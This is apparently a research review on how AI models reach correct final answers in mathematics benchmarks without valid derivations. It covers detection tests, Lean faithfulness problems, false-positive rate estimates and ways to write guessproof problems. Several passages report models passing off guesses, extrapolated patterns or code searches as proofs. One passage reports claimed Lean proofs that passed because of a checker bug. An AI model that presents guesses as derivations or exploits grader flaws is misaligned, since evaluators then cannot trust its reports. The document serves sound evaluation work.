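| Solve step by step | 52.8% | 32.4% | 41.8% | 0% |
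| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 48.5% | 14.6% | 42.9% | 15.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one possible | 48.1% | 12.9% | 42.7% | 18.1% |
| Follow a stated grading rule that allows complete enumeration | 51.5% | 16.9% | 44.6% | 15.0% |
| Name the method first, then mark guessed steps | 44.0% | 8.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

If a model gives an answer under the ordinary prompt but declines under a strict one, the answer probably came from a shortcut. But a strict prompt can also make a model give up on a problem it could have solved. In physics, naming the method first reduced the share of correct, unflagged answers from 26.7% to 20.9%. A model may also describe the same guess in more formal language, which would reduce flags without improving the mathematics.

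### Scoring a solution by how much it helps

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a candidate solution by how well it helps a model answer related questions, instead of asking a model whether the solution is correct. They show a solver model the original problem and the candidate solution, then ask it a related question whose answer they know. The candidate's score is the share of correct answers over 64 runs, averaged over the related questions. They expect a sound method to help the solver with similar problems, and a flawed one to mislead it or give it nothing to use.

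In one example, the task reduces to counting certain subsets, called left cells, of the symmetry group D₈. The correct count is 11,504. A wrong candidate counts the group's irreducible representations instead and gets 170. The related question is to count the left cells of another group, E₇, so a solver that follows the wrong candidate will count the wrong objects again.

The dataset has 192 expert-written problems, of which 70 are originals and 122 are related questions. Each original has nine solutions by language models, four correct and five incorrect, for a total of 630. Reviewers compared each final answer with the expert's and then read the derivation. Son and colleagues used the same four models as ordinary judges and as solvers, with 64 runs per candidate in both roles.

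| Model | Top-ranked solution is correct: judge | Top-ranked solution is correct: usefulness | Correct solution outranks a wrong one: judge | Correct solution outranks a wrong one: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

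Usefulness scores were much fairer to short expert solutions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong solution on 83% of problems, compared with 49% when the model acted as an ordinary judge. A random choice would be right about half the time.

The method works only when the related questions are of suitable difficulty. If they are too easy, the solver answers them without help, and if they are too hard, it fails even with a correct solution. On a set of contest problems, an ordinary judge ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, while ranking by usefulness did so 85.6% of the time.

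A high usefulness score doesn't establish that a solution contains a derivation. Suppose a model guesses the correct formula for the 2025 Olympiad tiling problem, n + 2√n − 3 for square values of n. A solver that reads this guess can find the right answer for a 2500 × 2500 grid, 2597, as easily as if it had read a complete proof. Usefulness scores can therefore expose a wrong rule, but they can't show that a correct rule lacks a proof.

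### Tests that need no judge

#### Asking for a proof afterwards

After the model answers, the evaluator can ask it in the same conversation to prove the answer, without revealing whether the answer is correct. If the model calls the answer a guess, repeats its examples or proves something weaker, it probably used a shortcut. But it may have had a derivation that it couldn't write out in full. A successful proof also doesn't show how the model first found the answer.

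The request is informative only if the model doesn't also claim to prove false statements. In BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues test this by asking models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 13.8% in March 2026, and up to two rounds of self-criticism raised this to 34.8%. The main remaining failure was that models kept trying to repair their proofs instead of rejecting the claim. GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to the August edition. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove the statement in 91.

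GPT-6 Astra also presented all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath, a final-answer benchmark, as guesses. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers were guesses. An evaluator can create a similar control for any problem by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to prove that a nearby wrong value is correct.

#### Moving past the end of a pattern

An evaluator who knows where a tempting pattern stops working can ask the next question about a value past that point. In the tiling problem, a model that correctly answers 11 for an 8 × 8 grid but gives 13 instead of 12 for a 9 × 9 grid has probably used GPT-5's wrong rule, (3n − 1)/2 rounded down.

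A wrong answer may come from a slip in a harder calculation rather than from the false pattern, so the evaluator should check whether it matches the value the pattern predicts. A correct answer rules out that pattern, but the model may have guessed a better one. Evaluators can also change a problem to help detect recalled answers, but then they aim to break a condition rather than a pattern.

#### Taking away code tools

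A model that uses code to search for a formula numerically or list small cases should become less accurate when it cannot run code. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven models with and without a Python tool on 1,000 competition problems, chosen so that code would help but would not be enough. Average accuracy was 43.3% with the tool and 37.8% without it.

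Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also compared the reasoning behind correct answers, using GPT-5 as the judge. On average, it preferred the solution written without code in 52.4% of comparisons. This difference was small, and it was reversed for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The gap generally grew with the number of tool calls, though this may be partly because harder problems need more calls. When the researchers read the solutions that their measures marked as most suspicious, they found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them.

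A model's accuracy may fall without Python because a valid derivation needs a long calculation. On the combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5% without Python and 70.5% with it, a difference the paper attributes to the computation Python supplies. An evaluator should therefore read what the programs did before treating such a fall as evidence of shortcuts. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have reached its answers by extending a pattern by hand.

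#### Comparing repeated attempts

An evaluator can give a model the same problem several times and compare the reasoning as well as the answers. If the attempts reach the same number through arguments that contradict one another, at least one of those arguments is wrong, and the model may have guessed or remembered the number. Different valid proofs can look unrelated, though, so the evaluator has to find an actual contradiction.

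An answer that appears in only a few attempts is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model may find a real proof only occasionally. In additional runs on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, Burnham reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts and problem 1 in two of four. Each solution was a Lean proof or disproof that passed verification. Agreement between attempts doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since three attempts at Naskręcki's problem produced similar wrong guesses.

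### Lean and the meaning of the formal statement

A Lean proof of a formal statement can't contain heuristic steps. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, doesn't accept a pattern that holds up to n = 8 or a match to 50 decimals as a proof for all cases. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the question.

The formal statement of a final-answer problem has to contain the whole claim about the answer. For example, if the formal version of the tiling answer states only that 2112 tiles are enough, a model can prove it with a construction, without showing that fewer tiles are not enough.

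Small changes in the wording of a formal statement can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only one is faithful. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third states only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivial because x can be y itself.

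In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings and confirmed 398 faults, though these totals count some shared problems more than once. Many warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and division by zero gives 0, so a formula's meaning can change without causing an error.

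A misstated problem can be impossible or much too easy to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. Language models can help find such errors, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 difficult examples, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

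A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 also allowed at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to appear successful without ordinary kernel verification. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, a stricter checker designed to resist cheating, but humans still need to review the benchmark's 68 problem statements. Google's Formal Conjectures project supplied 50 of them, and AI wrote the other 18.

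Translating a valid proof into Lean can be a large project, so a failure to produce a Lean proof is not good evidence of a shortcut. Burnham cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked one of the results the proof used. Evaluators can save this effort for important answers that have passed tests requiring less work. Before translating a proof, they should try the formal definitions on a small case, such as the 4 × 4 grid that needs five tiles.

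### Choosing a test

The cheapest useful test depends on the suspected shortcut:

| Suspected shortcut | Cheapest useful test | Result that points to it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from small cases | Compute a case beyond those listed | The formula fails there | The formula may fail later |
| Closed form from decimals | Recompute with twice as many digits | The match breaks or the coefficients change | The numbers may differ further on |
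| Assumed symmetry or typical case | Try unequal values or a special arrangement | A better value appears | A better one may exist elsewhere |
| Unproved conjecture | Ask for the exact statement and open its source | The source has no proof or adds a condition | The proof may contain an error |
| Probabilistic model | Compare its prediction with an exact count | The gap is much larger than random variation | A small correction may be missing |
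| Recalled answer | Change a condition that the answer needs | The model repeats the old answer | The model may have recalled a general formula |
| Code search presented as proof | Ask why the search covers every case | The program skipped cases or stopped at the first match | The program may contain a bug |

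## Measuring how often correct answers lack a valid derivation

The false-positive rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose derivation is invalid or incomplete. It equals 1 − (proof accuracy / answer accuracy). Evaluators have to estimate this rate to know how much of a benchmark score consists of false positives, because tests on single solutions can't show that.

Many studies instead report the gap, which is answer accuracy minus proof accuracy. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems. The first gives 80 correct answers and validly derives 60 of them, while the second gives 30 and validly derives 10. The gap is 20 percentage points for both models, but the share of correct answers without a valid derivation is 25% for the first and 67% for the second. The gap measures how far a benchmark score overstates what a model can derive, but a reader deciding how much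 to trust the reasoning behind a correct answer needs the share.

If a study reports only proof accuracy, the false-positive rate still has an upper bound, because answer accuracy can't exceed 100%. For example, a model with 90% proof accuracy has a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

In medical statistics, "false-positive rate" usually means the share of all invalid cases that pass a test. The first model has 40 solutions without a valid derivation, and 20 of them have the right answer, so its false-positive rate in that sense is 50%.

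### Sampling error in small audits

An auditor who reads 20 correct answers and finds 6 false positives estimates a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. The interval contains every rate r for which the observed 30% is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/20). If the auditor finds no false positives among the 20 solutions, the interval still runs from 0% to 16%. To estimate a rate near 30% to within 5 points, the auditor has to read about 320 solutions.

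These intervals assume that the auditor picked the solutions at random from all the correct answers and that the solutions are independent. But twenty attempts at one problem may all use the same shortcut. An auditor with limited time should therefore read one solution to each of many problems.

### What human graders found on contest problems

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. To compare answers with proofs, the researchers told the models to write full solutions to 112 final-answer problems from MathArena. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer, running a model again if necessary, and the judges then checked the arguments.

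Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but o3's proofs were worse. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's "answers" contained a correct proof. If "answers" means correct answers, the false-positive rate is 40.5%. If it means answers to all the problems, the reported loss of almost 30% implies a false-positive rate of between 30% and 33%, depending on whether the loss is relative or in percentage points. The second reading fits the reported loss better, because the first would require a relative loss of about 40%, or an answer accuracy of only about 74% if the loss is in percentage points.

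Either way, the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to be due to chance. With about 100 correct answers per model, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15% for a measured rate of 8%, and about 25% to 43% for a rate of 33%.

Judges' mistakes matter most when the rate is low. Two judges graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If judges err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If they wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs and wrongly accept 5% of invalid ones, a true rate of 3% would be measured as about 8%. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured rate could therefore come from grading error.

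The more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus included only 114 admissions that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of them.

On harder problems, older models did far worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from IMO shortlists. Only 12.5% of o1's correct answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a fully correct solution. None of the correct answers from o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0 did. The false-positive rates were therefore between 86% and 100%. These percentages may come from very few correct answers, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven.

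### How grading standards change the rate

IneqMath, the inequality benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, applies a stricter standard, counting a solution towards overall accuracy only if it passes five model judges. One judge checks the final answer, and the other four check for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified numerical approximations and arithmetic mistakes. IMO medallists wrote the benchmark's 200 test problems. The solver must find the best possible constant in 96 of them and choose among six answers about how two expressions compare in the other 104.

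On average, the models had an answer accuracy of 43.0% and an overall accuracy of 5.0%. Dividing one by the other gives the rate in the last column:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap in points | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 | 43% |
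| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 | 14% |
| Average | 43.0% | 5.0% | 38.0 | 88% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest gap in the table mainly because it gave only 14 correct answers. The other judges rejected two of them, and with so small a sample the interval for its rate runs from 4% to 40%. The models' 10,000-token limit probably stopped it before it reached most of its answers.

The judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions, conclusions drawn from a few examples in 59.7%, invalid numerical approximations in 26.9%, and arithmetic mistakes in 6.8%. One solution can fail in several ways, so these percentages overlap. They also include solutions with wrong answers, so they do not describe the false positives alone.

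Random guessing does not explain the high average, because the average rate was lower on the multiple-choice problems (86%) than on the problems that asked for a constant (91%). A random choice among six options is right one time in six, so lucky guesses should have raised the rate on the multiple-choice problems.

The results differ from the Open Proof Corpus's partly because of the grading. The corpus's human judges had guidelines on which omissions to tolerate, while in IneqMath a solution fails if any judge objects. On solutions that humans had also marked, the arithmetic judge agreed with the human markers only 71% of the time, while the other three step judges agreed 91% to 96% of the time.

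OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower false-positive rate than o3 in the Open Proof Corpus but a much higher one on IneqMath. The token limit may have contributed to this reversal, because o3 answered far fewer IneqMath problems correctly and these may have been the easier ones. False-positive rates on one benchmark are therefore a poor guide to which model to trust on another.

A model judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports that one prompt made judges more likely to reject correct proofs. In the paper's tests, balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on valid proofs and on invalid ones, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7% across models. If the best of these judges were equally accurate on both kinds of proof, the measured false-positive rate would be about 16% when the actual rate was 5%.

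### Repeated attempts

Giving a model many attempts raises its answer accuracy but doesn't remove false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models on contest problems. Human annotators checked the solutions with correct answers for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer. Logical errors were the most common fault.

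The researchers compared two ways of scoring N attempts. In best-of-N, a second model submits the attempt it rates highest. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt has the right answer. The gap between answer accuracy and the annotators' verdicts persisted as N grew. Many more problems counted as solved under pass@N than under best-of-N, but much of that advantage disappeared when the annotators checked the reasoning.

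Pass@N is highly vulnerable to lucky guesses. Suppose a model can't derive an answer but guesses it correctly in 1% of attempts, a rate that informed guessing could easily reach. The chance of at least one correct guess in 256 attempts is then 92%, so pass@256 will usually count the problem as solved. The same concern applies to counts of FrontierMath problems that a model has solved at least once.

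Wang and colleagues also found that the rate increased with difficulty. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, it was higher on olympiad-level problems than on easier contest problems. This would happen if a model's derivations failed on hard problems more often than its guesses did, because guesses would then make up more of the correct answers.

Some of their comparisons rest on very few solutions. On 90 AIME problems, they report a false-positive rate of 25.9% for a small Qwen model trained only on whether its final answers were correct, and 16.0% for another version of the same size. Given the models' accuracies, these percentages correspond to 7 false positives among 27 correct answers and 4 among 25. The confidence intervals are about 13% to 45% and 6% to 35%, so the counts don't establish that the two models differ in this rate.

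### Asking for a full proof

A solver can have a derivation without writing it down, so the rate also depends on what the model was told to write and which text the graders read. Wang and colleagues checked the write-ups of 69 correct answers by a version of DeepSeek R1 for errors and found that many left out details needed to check the argument. In two cases, the write-up contained an error although the trace was correct, so graders who read only the traces would have passed both.

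The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the results. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested models on 382 final-answer contest problems and required a rigorous proof for each. A solution passed if its answer was correct and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the justification complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems. Its score fell by 31.7 points when the prompt strongly encouraged brevity, and the median fall across 11 models was 10.9 points.

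Petrov and colleagues explain that brevity led models to skip important steps or state them without proof. A single instruction about style can therefore make the same model appear to have a much higher false-positive rate on the same problems. An audit of the ungraded explanations on FrontierMath could likewise mistake a short write-up for a missing derivation.

### Rates for newer models

The rates from the Open Proof Corpus, IneqMath and the study by Wang and colleagues describe models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer models have superseded all of these models, so the rates should not be applied to current ones.

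Results published by Petrov and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the best models are now much better at writing proofs for contest problems. Petrov and colleagues don't report answer accuracy for each model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's proof accuracy of 93.4% means that its false-positive rate was at most 6.6%. For the older GPT-5.4, the limit is 13.7%. These limits depend on grading by GPT-OSS-120B. In a check of 200 solutions, the grading procedure wrongly accepted ten incomplete solutions and wrongly rejected three valid ones, so the true limits may be a few points higher.

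The same check gives a rough rate for a wider mix of models. Petrov and colleagues found that final-answer grading disagreed with GPT-5.4's grading of the full proofs on 27% of 200 solutions. A solution with a wrong answer almost never has a valid proof, so nearly all of these 54 disagreements must be correct answers whose proofs GPT-5.4 rejected. The 13 main models had an average proof accuracy of 54%, so if the sample was typical, about 81% of the solutions had correct answers, and a third of those were false positives. Weaker models released in the same year still produce false positives on these problems, even if strong models rarely do.

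In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argued that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. Their evidence comes from a test in which 24 models checked 300 short proofs in formal logic, half of them correct. In the simpler version of the task, a model only had to say whether each proof was correct. In the full version, it also had to identify the first error in an incorrect proof.

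| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and error | Correct verdicts that failed the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 55% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 94% | 3% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, falls as the gap narrows. The column still understates how often the models guessed, because a model that called a valid proof correct didn't have to explain why. GPT-4o's verdicts were no more accurate than random guessing.

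These results are only indirect evidence about final-answer mathematics. A model can't judge a logic proof by fitting a formula to small cases or matching a decimal, so the experiment doesn't test the main shortcuts that produce a correct number. On harder problems, Ren and colleagues' panel still flagged 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers as hacks, though the panel's standard also counts some proved answers as hacks.

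### Research-style problems

The false-positive rate is least certain for research-style problems, where the answers are hardest to check. FrontierMath's scores do not measure it, and mathematicians have published comments on only five of the Tier 4 solutions. Even if all five had been valid and Epoch AI had chosen them at random, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would extend up to 43%.

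First Proof's questions come from mathematicians' own research and require proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that the best AI systems available failed on nearly all of the first ten questions. They wrote long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong instead of admitting that they did not know. These failures don't give a false-positive rate, because that rate counts only solutions with a correct final answer.

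Human graders are also less reliable at this level. The IMProofBench evaluators agreed about incorrect logic 66.7% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 21% of the time, and a true false-positive rate of 5% would appear as about 24%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 18 questions, but it suggests that a research-level audit needs several graders per solution and a way to settle their disagreements.

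A strong model's correct Tier 4 solutions are few enough that a complete audit would be feasible. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on 43 problems, which means 42 correct answers. Reading all 42 solutions would show how many lack a valid derivation, barring grading errors. The rate on similar problems would be less certain. If 4 of the 42 lacked a valid derivation, the interval for that rate would run from about 4% to 22%.

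## Writing problems that resist extrapolation and numerical guessing

Benchmark writers can prevent some false positives by writing problems for which the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in 2024, it described the problems as "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skips the mathematical work should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Reviewers also checked that shortcuts and pattern matching would generally fail. The surest way to check this is to try them.

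### A procedure for testing a draft

The writer starts with a draft, a full solution and a note of which step the problem should test.

1. List the shortcuts open to a solver with a computer. The prompt that Ren and colleagues used to forbid shortcuts is a convenient checklist. It covers searching numerically for the answer, enumerating candidates, extending a pattern from small cases, fitting the constants in a guessed formula, and guessing an answer that meets the conditions. The writer should add looking up the result.
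2. Attempt each shortcut without using the solution, but with the same tools as the solver. On FrontierMath these include Python libraries for finite fields, networks and p-adic numbers.
3. If a shortcut works, change the problem so that the shortcut fails but the intended derivation still succeeds. Recompute the answer and return to step 1, because the change may have opened another shortcut.
4. When every shortcut fails, give the problem to current models with code and web search, and read any correct solutions.

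The models in step 4 should be free to take shortcuts, since solvers of the finished problem will be free to take them too. They also need several attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight in total, so either run alone would have missed two.

Step 2 can reveal a search that the writer overlooked. A public problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* defines a sequence a(n) by a recurrence with coefficients of up to 12 digits, starting with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find the smallest prime p ≡ 4 (mod 7) for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers, meaning that a(n) and a(m) agree modulo any chosen power of p whenever a high enough power of p divides n − m. The published solution shows that p must divide two large integers, which leaves only 9811.

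A solver could instead test the primes in order. A program that compares terms only modulo p wrongly stops at 11, because a(n) happens to leave the same remainder as n on division by 11. Comparing terms modulo p² exposes the mistake, and a program that makes both comparisons reaches 9811 after about 200 primes, without the published argument. To block this search, the writer could choose larger coefficients so that the right prime has 20 digits. Testing primes in order would then take far too long, while the published argument would need only a greatest common divisor.

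### Why a large parameter is not enough

If a problem's answer is a polynomial of degree 4 in n, asking about n = 10¹⁰⁰ instead of n = 100 does not prevent extrapolation, because five values still determine the polynomial. A larger n also does not prevent extrapolation when the answer follows a short recurrence.

Another public FrontierMath problem asks for the number of quadruples of 1000 × 1000 matrices that satisfy certain equations, counting two quadruples as the same if they differ only by a change of basis. The equations describe the symmetric group S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects. Every solution splits into blocks of seven types, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the answer is the number of ways to build a total size of 1000 from these types, which is 625,243,878,951. As the matrix size varies, the counts follow a recurrence whose order is the sum of the seven sizes,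 26. Anyone with the first 52 counts could fit this recurrence and compute the answer for size one million almost as easily as for size 1000.

The problem resists extrapolation because those 52 counts are hard to get. A program can't list all complex matrices, because there are infinitely many. Working out the smallest sizes by hand gives 2, 3 and 4, which suggests n + 1, but the next count is 7.

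A writer still worried about a fit could raise the order. For the group of rearrangements of ten objects, the block sizes add up to 9,496. A fit would then use 18,992 counts, far more than the 1,000 needed to reach the target directly. A solver who recognises the group can still use the same derivation.

### Changes that block other shortcuts

A standard heuristic fails if the answer depends on a correction that the heuristic omits. The public FrontierMath problem related to Artin's conjecture is to find the share of primes p for which the powers of 2 modulo p take longer to repeat than the powers of 3. Epoch AI describes an "obvious guess" that treats the conditions at different primes q as independent, and the powers of 2 and 3 as unrelated. This guess is wrong at q = 2 and q = 3, because √2 is a combination of eighth roots of 1, and √3 is a combination of twelfth roots of 1. The version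 on Epoch AI's website requires seven decimals, which also rules out estimating the share by counting. A count over a million primes typically has an error of about 0.0005, and reducing that to 10⁻⁷ would take about 25 trillion primes.

In an optimisation problem, the writer can move the optimum away from the symmetric point. If there are only a few variables, a numerical search from random starting points will still find the optimum. Moving it works better in problems about large arrangements, such as the 2025 Olympiad tiling problem.

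A problem writer can prevent a solver from identifying a closed form from its decimals by using more constants or larger coefficients than the available precision can detect. If direct computation gives only 15 reliable digits, a search over six numbers can detect coefficients of at most two digits, so it would miss five-digit coefficients. The question must also depend on the exact form, because a solver can read a rounded value from the decimals.

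### One problem through three revisions

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold. One public FrontierMath problem asks how many nonzero solutions the equation x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 has in the field with 5¹⁸ elements, counting multiples of a solution as the same solution. Suppose a writer begins with the field with 5¹⁷ elements instead.

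A short program finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions in the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements. The obvious rule is q + 1, where q is the number of elements. This rule gives the right answer for q = 5¹⁷, so the large exponent does not prevent someone from guessing the answer from small cases.

A substitution explains why the rule is correct here. If x, y and z are all nonzero, set z = 1 and divide the equation by x, which gives x²y + y³/x + 1 = 0. With u = x²y and v = y³/x, this becomes u + v + 1 = 0, which has q − 2 solutions with u and v nonzero. Unless 7 divides q − 1, these match one-to-one with the solutions in which x, y and z are all nonzero. Adding the three solutions in which two coordinates are zero gives q + 1. When q is a power of 5, 7 divides q − 1 only if the exponent is a multiple of 6, so the first exception is 5⁶ = 15,625.

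The first revision changes the exponent to 18, as in the public problem. The rule then fails, giving 3,814,697,265,626, which is 11,718,750 too low. But a fast program can also count the solutions for q = 5⁶ by checking about 244 million pairs (x, y). It finds 16,376 solutions, 750 more than the rule predicts. Since 750 is 6 × √15,625, the solver may guess that the count is q + 1 + 6√q whenever the exponent is a multiple of 6. That guess gives the right answer for 5¹⁸.

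The second revision uses exponent 24. This changes the sign of the correction, making the count q + 1 − 6√q, so the solver's new rule is wrong. However, a solver who suspects that the sign might change has only two candidates, so the problem is still far from meeting Epoch AI's 1% limit.

In the third revision, the writer replaces 5²⁴ with 11¹⁸. The corrections now occur at every third exponent, and the first three are +204, −5,886 and +128,724. From the third on, each correction is −68 times the previous one minus 1,331 times the one before that. Fitting this recurrence without theory would require four corrections, the last from a field with about 3 trillion elements. Finding even the second by direct search would require checking about 3 trillion pairs, so such a search is likely to find only the first.

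| Version | Field size q | Shortcut | Shortcut's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5¹⁷ | q + 1 | 762,939,453,126 | 762,939,453,126 |
| First revision | 5¹⁸ | q + 1 | 3,814,697,265,626 | 3,814,708,984,376 |
| Second revision | 5²⁴ | q + 1 + 6√q | 59,604,646,240,234,376 | 59,604,643,310,546,876 |
| Third revision | 11¹⁸ | q + 1 ± 6√q | Wrong with either sign | 5,559,917,322,116,628,236 |

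Replacing 5 with 2 would have been a mistake because a solver could then fit the recurrence in seconds: the first four corrections become 15, −27, 15 and 141, and the last comes from a field with only 4,096 elements.

The intended derivation works for every version. A theorem of André Weil implies that the number of solutions in the field with pⁿ elements is pⁿ + 1 minus the sum of the nth powers of six complex numbers. For this equation, the first three counts determine all six numbers. The published solution uses the counts 6, 26 and 126, and for p = 11 the counts 12, 122 and 1,536 work the same way. A solver who knows the theorem can therefore prove the answer from the same small cases that mislead someone who extrapolates.

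### Errors in FrontierMath

A problem designed to mislead solvers who extrapolate can also mislead its writer. If the writer had checked the problem for 5¹⁸ only against the first three counts and stored q + 1 as the answer, grading would have accepted the extrapolated answer and rejected the correctly derived one. Epoch AI rates this problem as low difficulty, yet it thanks three people for finding errors in the code and solution it first published. The corrected solution still has 215 in one formula where 125 belongs.

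Estimates of how many FrontierMath problems had errors rose over time. In 2024 Epoch AI reviewed a random subsample a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* puts the estimate at the benchmark's release at 7%. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

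| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the benchmark's errors "small but critical". It reports that after the corrections, all models' scores rose but their rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led the corrected benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

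Epoch AI does not attribute the errors to the effort to make problems guessproof. The revision affected 43% of problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, so the figures don't show that harder problems had more errors. Tier 4 lost a larger share of its problems, however, at 14% compared with less than 2% for Tiers 1 to 3.

Some errors came from the grading program or the wording of a problem. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed the grader for one Tier 4 problem and the statement of another, and corrected the wording of a public problem, PLD1. Several models had correctly answered the misstated version of PLD1 with 281,718,171,540, the expected number of descents in the stack-sorting problem, rounded down. Epoch AI attributes the misstatement to a mathematical typo in the original submission and considers that version somewhat more straightforward than the problems it wants even in the lower tiers.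 The models' success on it therefore doesn't show whether the same shortcuts would work on the intended problem.

The misstated version also fails the test in step 2, because a solver can get the stored answer from the rough growth rate alone. Asking for ten times the expectation, rounded down, would have blocked that shortcut, since the exact formula gives 2,817,181,715,402 and the growth rate gives 2,817,181,715,409. A solver could still extrapolate the exact formula from small cases.

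### Riemann-Bench

Writers can reduce errors by having other experts solve each problem independently. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a private benchmark of 25 research-level problems checked this way. Mathematics professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates wrote the problems, drawing on their own research. For each problem, two experts each had to reach the correct answer without seeing the writer's solution. They also looked for ambiguity and missing information. The writers revised or dropped problems that failed.

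Having two experts solve the problem independently is a stronger check on the stored answer than having someone read the writer's solution, because a reader can follow the writer into the same mistake. It can still miss an error if both experts rely on the same false assumption. It also takes a lot of expert time. An expert estimated that the sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours to solve from scratch, so two independent solutions would take 80 to 100 hours.

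Riemann-Bench's rules focus less on guessing. Each problem must have a unique closed-form answer that a program can check, but Garre and colleagues do not list a test for shortcuts like the one in Epoch AI's 2024 rules. If a model can compute the quantity to many digits, it may even be able to find the closed form by searching for integer relations. Models can use Python and web search without a token limit, so they have every tool they need for such a search.

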